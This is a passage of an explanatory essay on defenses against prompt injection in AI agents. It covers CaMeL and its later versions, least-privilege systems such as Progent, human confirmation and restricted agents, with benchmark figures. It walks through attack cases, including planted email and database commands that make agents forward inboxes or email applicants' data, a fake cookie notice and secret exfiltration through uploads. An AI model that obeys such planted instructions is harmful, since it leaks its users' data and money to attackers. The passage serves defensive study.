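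- A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
- A second model reads the email. It has no tools, and all it can return is an email address.
- The software that runs the program labels the email as untrusted. Anything derived from the email gets the same label, including the address.
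- Before the reminder goes out, the software checks a rule that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains a thief's command to forward the whole inbox. The planning model never receives the command. The second model may treat it as a genuine instruction but can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. The thief would do better to trick the second model into returning the thief's address as Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no labels, would have sent the reminder to the thief, but CaMeL's rule catches the attempt.

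CaMeL leaves open the gap about who is speaking but makes it much less useful to an adversary. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

The loss of completed tasks can be much larger. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who built a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the rules off, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with another, but with the rules on it completed only 18 with either. Among the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the rules and none of 588 with them. The rules therefore added little protection against these attacks and reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew they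 could not influence the planner would concentrate on falsifying data, which only the rules guard against.

The rules reduce how many tasks an agent completes, because users often want it to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants the payment to use a stranger's account number. Garby and colleagues let their planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has read any. Their agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Task completion also depends heavily on which rules are chosen. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 62.5% of tasks under one set of rules and 33.2% under another, compared with 83.7% when it had only a repeated reminder of the user's request.

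### Later versions and what they miss

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives orders to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, set up a team in which every agent ran CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated everything it received as its user's words, including the planted command, and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Their new version sends instructions and data between agents separately. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with the original and never with the new version. (GPT-5.5 resisted all of these fixed attacks without any help.)

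On a benchmark of industrial tasks, the original CaMeL lowered success rates by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new version lowered success rates slightly more. Stronger models seem to handle the restrictions better, probably because they are better at planning for things they cannot see.

Agents that use a screen require even more planning ahead, since the planner has to prepare for every window that might pop up. Plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The protected agent kept 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance when success on any of five attempts counted, and 28% on a single attempt. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan against the rules before any of it runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer without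 the required approval, the check shows the planner which step breaks the rule, and the planner can add the missing approval.

None of these versions can check whether a statement is true. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent mistook the advertisement for one, clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent were similar. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels showing where data came from could not help, because the user really had given the file that authority. The agent needed to know a fact about its situation, namely whether the bill was genuine.

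The software can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop that its labels do not cover. Whether the rules block an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who could cause enough retries might extract that secret one bit at a time.

### Least privilege

A simpler restriction is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises invoices may need to read one folder, but it does not need to make payments. This limits the damage from all four kinds of gap, because the agent cannot take an action it lacks permission for, whatever it believes.

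Progent, a system of this type, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the Progent developers' results on AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed more of its users' tasks with Progent than without it, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it. Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent on a small open model, using an attack written with knowledge of the defense. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the 4.2% for standard attacks. They tried only one handmade attack, so a determined adversary might do better.

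Rules of this kind have to cover what an agent sends as well as where it sends it. Singh and Srinivasa studied an agent that uploads status reports to an approved service, and a planted instruction that makes it add a secret to the upload. Cutting off the network stopped the leak, but in the larger of their two main experiments the agent then completed only 12 of 24 ordinary runs. When they allowed approved uploads again, the secrets went out with the reports. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file missed secrets sent without the rest of their line. In a further test, requiring the exact expected report stopped both attacks but also rejected reports with harmless formatting differences. The researchers then loosened the rule to accept those reports. The experiments were small and used one model, but they show that a rule may need a lot of detail to be both safe and convenient.

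### Asking a person

An agent can also stop and ask its user, as CaMeL does when a recipient is unknown. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confidently wrong. In CaMeL, the label on the data triggers the question, regardless of how confident the model is.

Confirmation by a person mainly addresses gaps about who is speaking and what situation the system is in, and it works if the person knows something the system does not. The staff of Claudius's shop could have asked a director whether the board had really met. But a well-forged bill may fool the person too.

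Too many approval requests exhaust the user's attention. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning about "user fatigue", in which people start approving everything. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. The user would face an attack about once every 20 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless requests. Even experts make mistakes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers would reduce the number of requests.

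### Fewer powers, not less understanding

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes restriction furthest. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it says, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The designs achieve this by limiting which tasks an agent can do. A mail assistant built this way might sort and summarise messages but be unable to send any.

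Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma also includes deliberately limited systems, which are easily confused with systems that are safe because they are inept. Suppose a thief has persuaded two mail assistants to forward an inbox. The first has a send button but cannot find it, and the second has no send button. If their owners install a better model in each, the first may well forward the inbox, just as Claude Opus 4.6 completed every attack it attempted where Sonnet 3.7 had often failed. The second will write better summaries but still be unable to send anything, so its owner does not have to keep the model weak to prevent the theft.

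Like least privilege, narrowing limits the harm from all four kinds of gap, but only the harm an attacker could do through the powers it removes. An attacker can still trick the second assistant into writing a false summary, which its owner may act on. The owner also has to write and send every reply, which may be the work they wanted an assistant to do.
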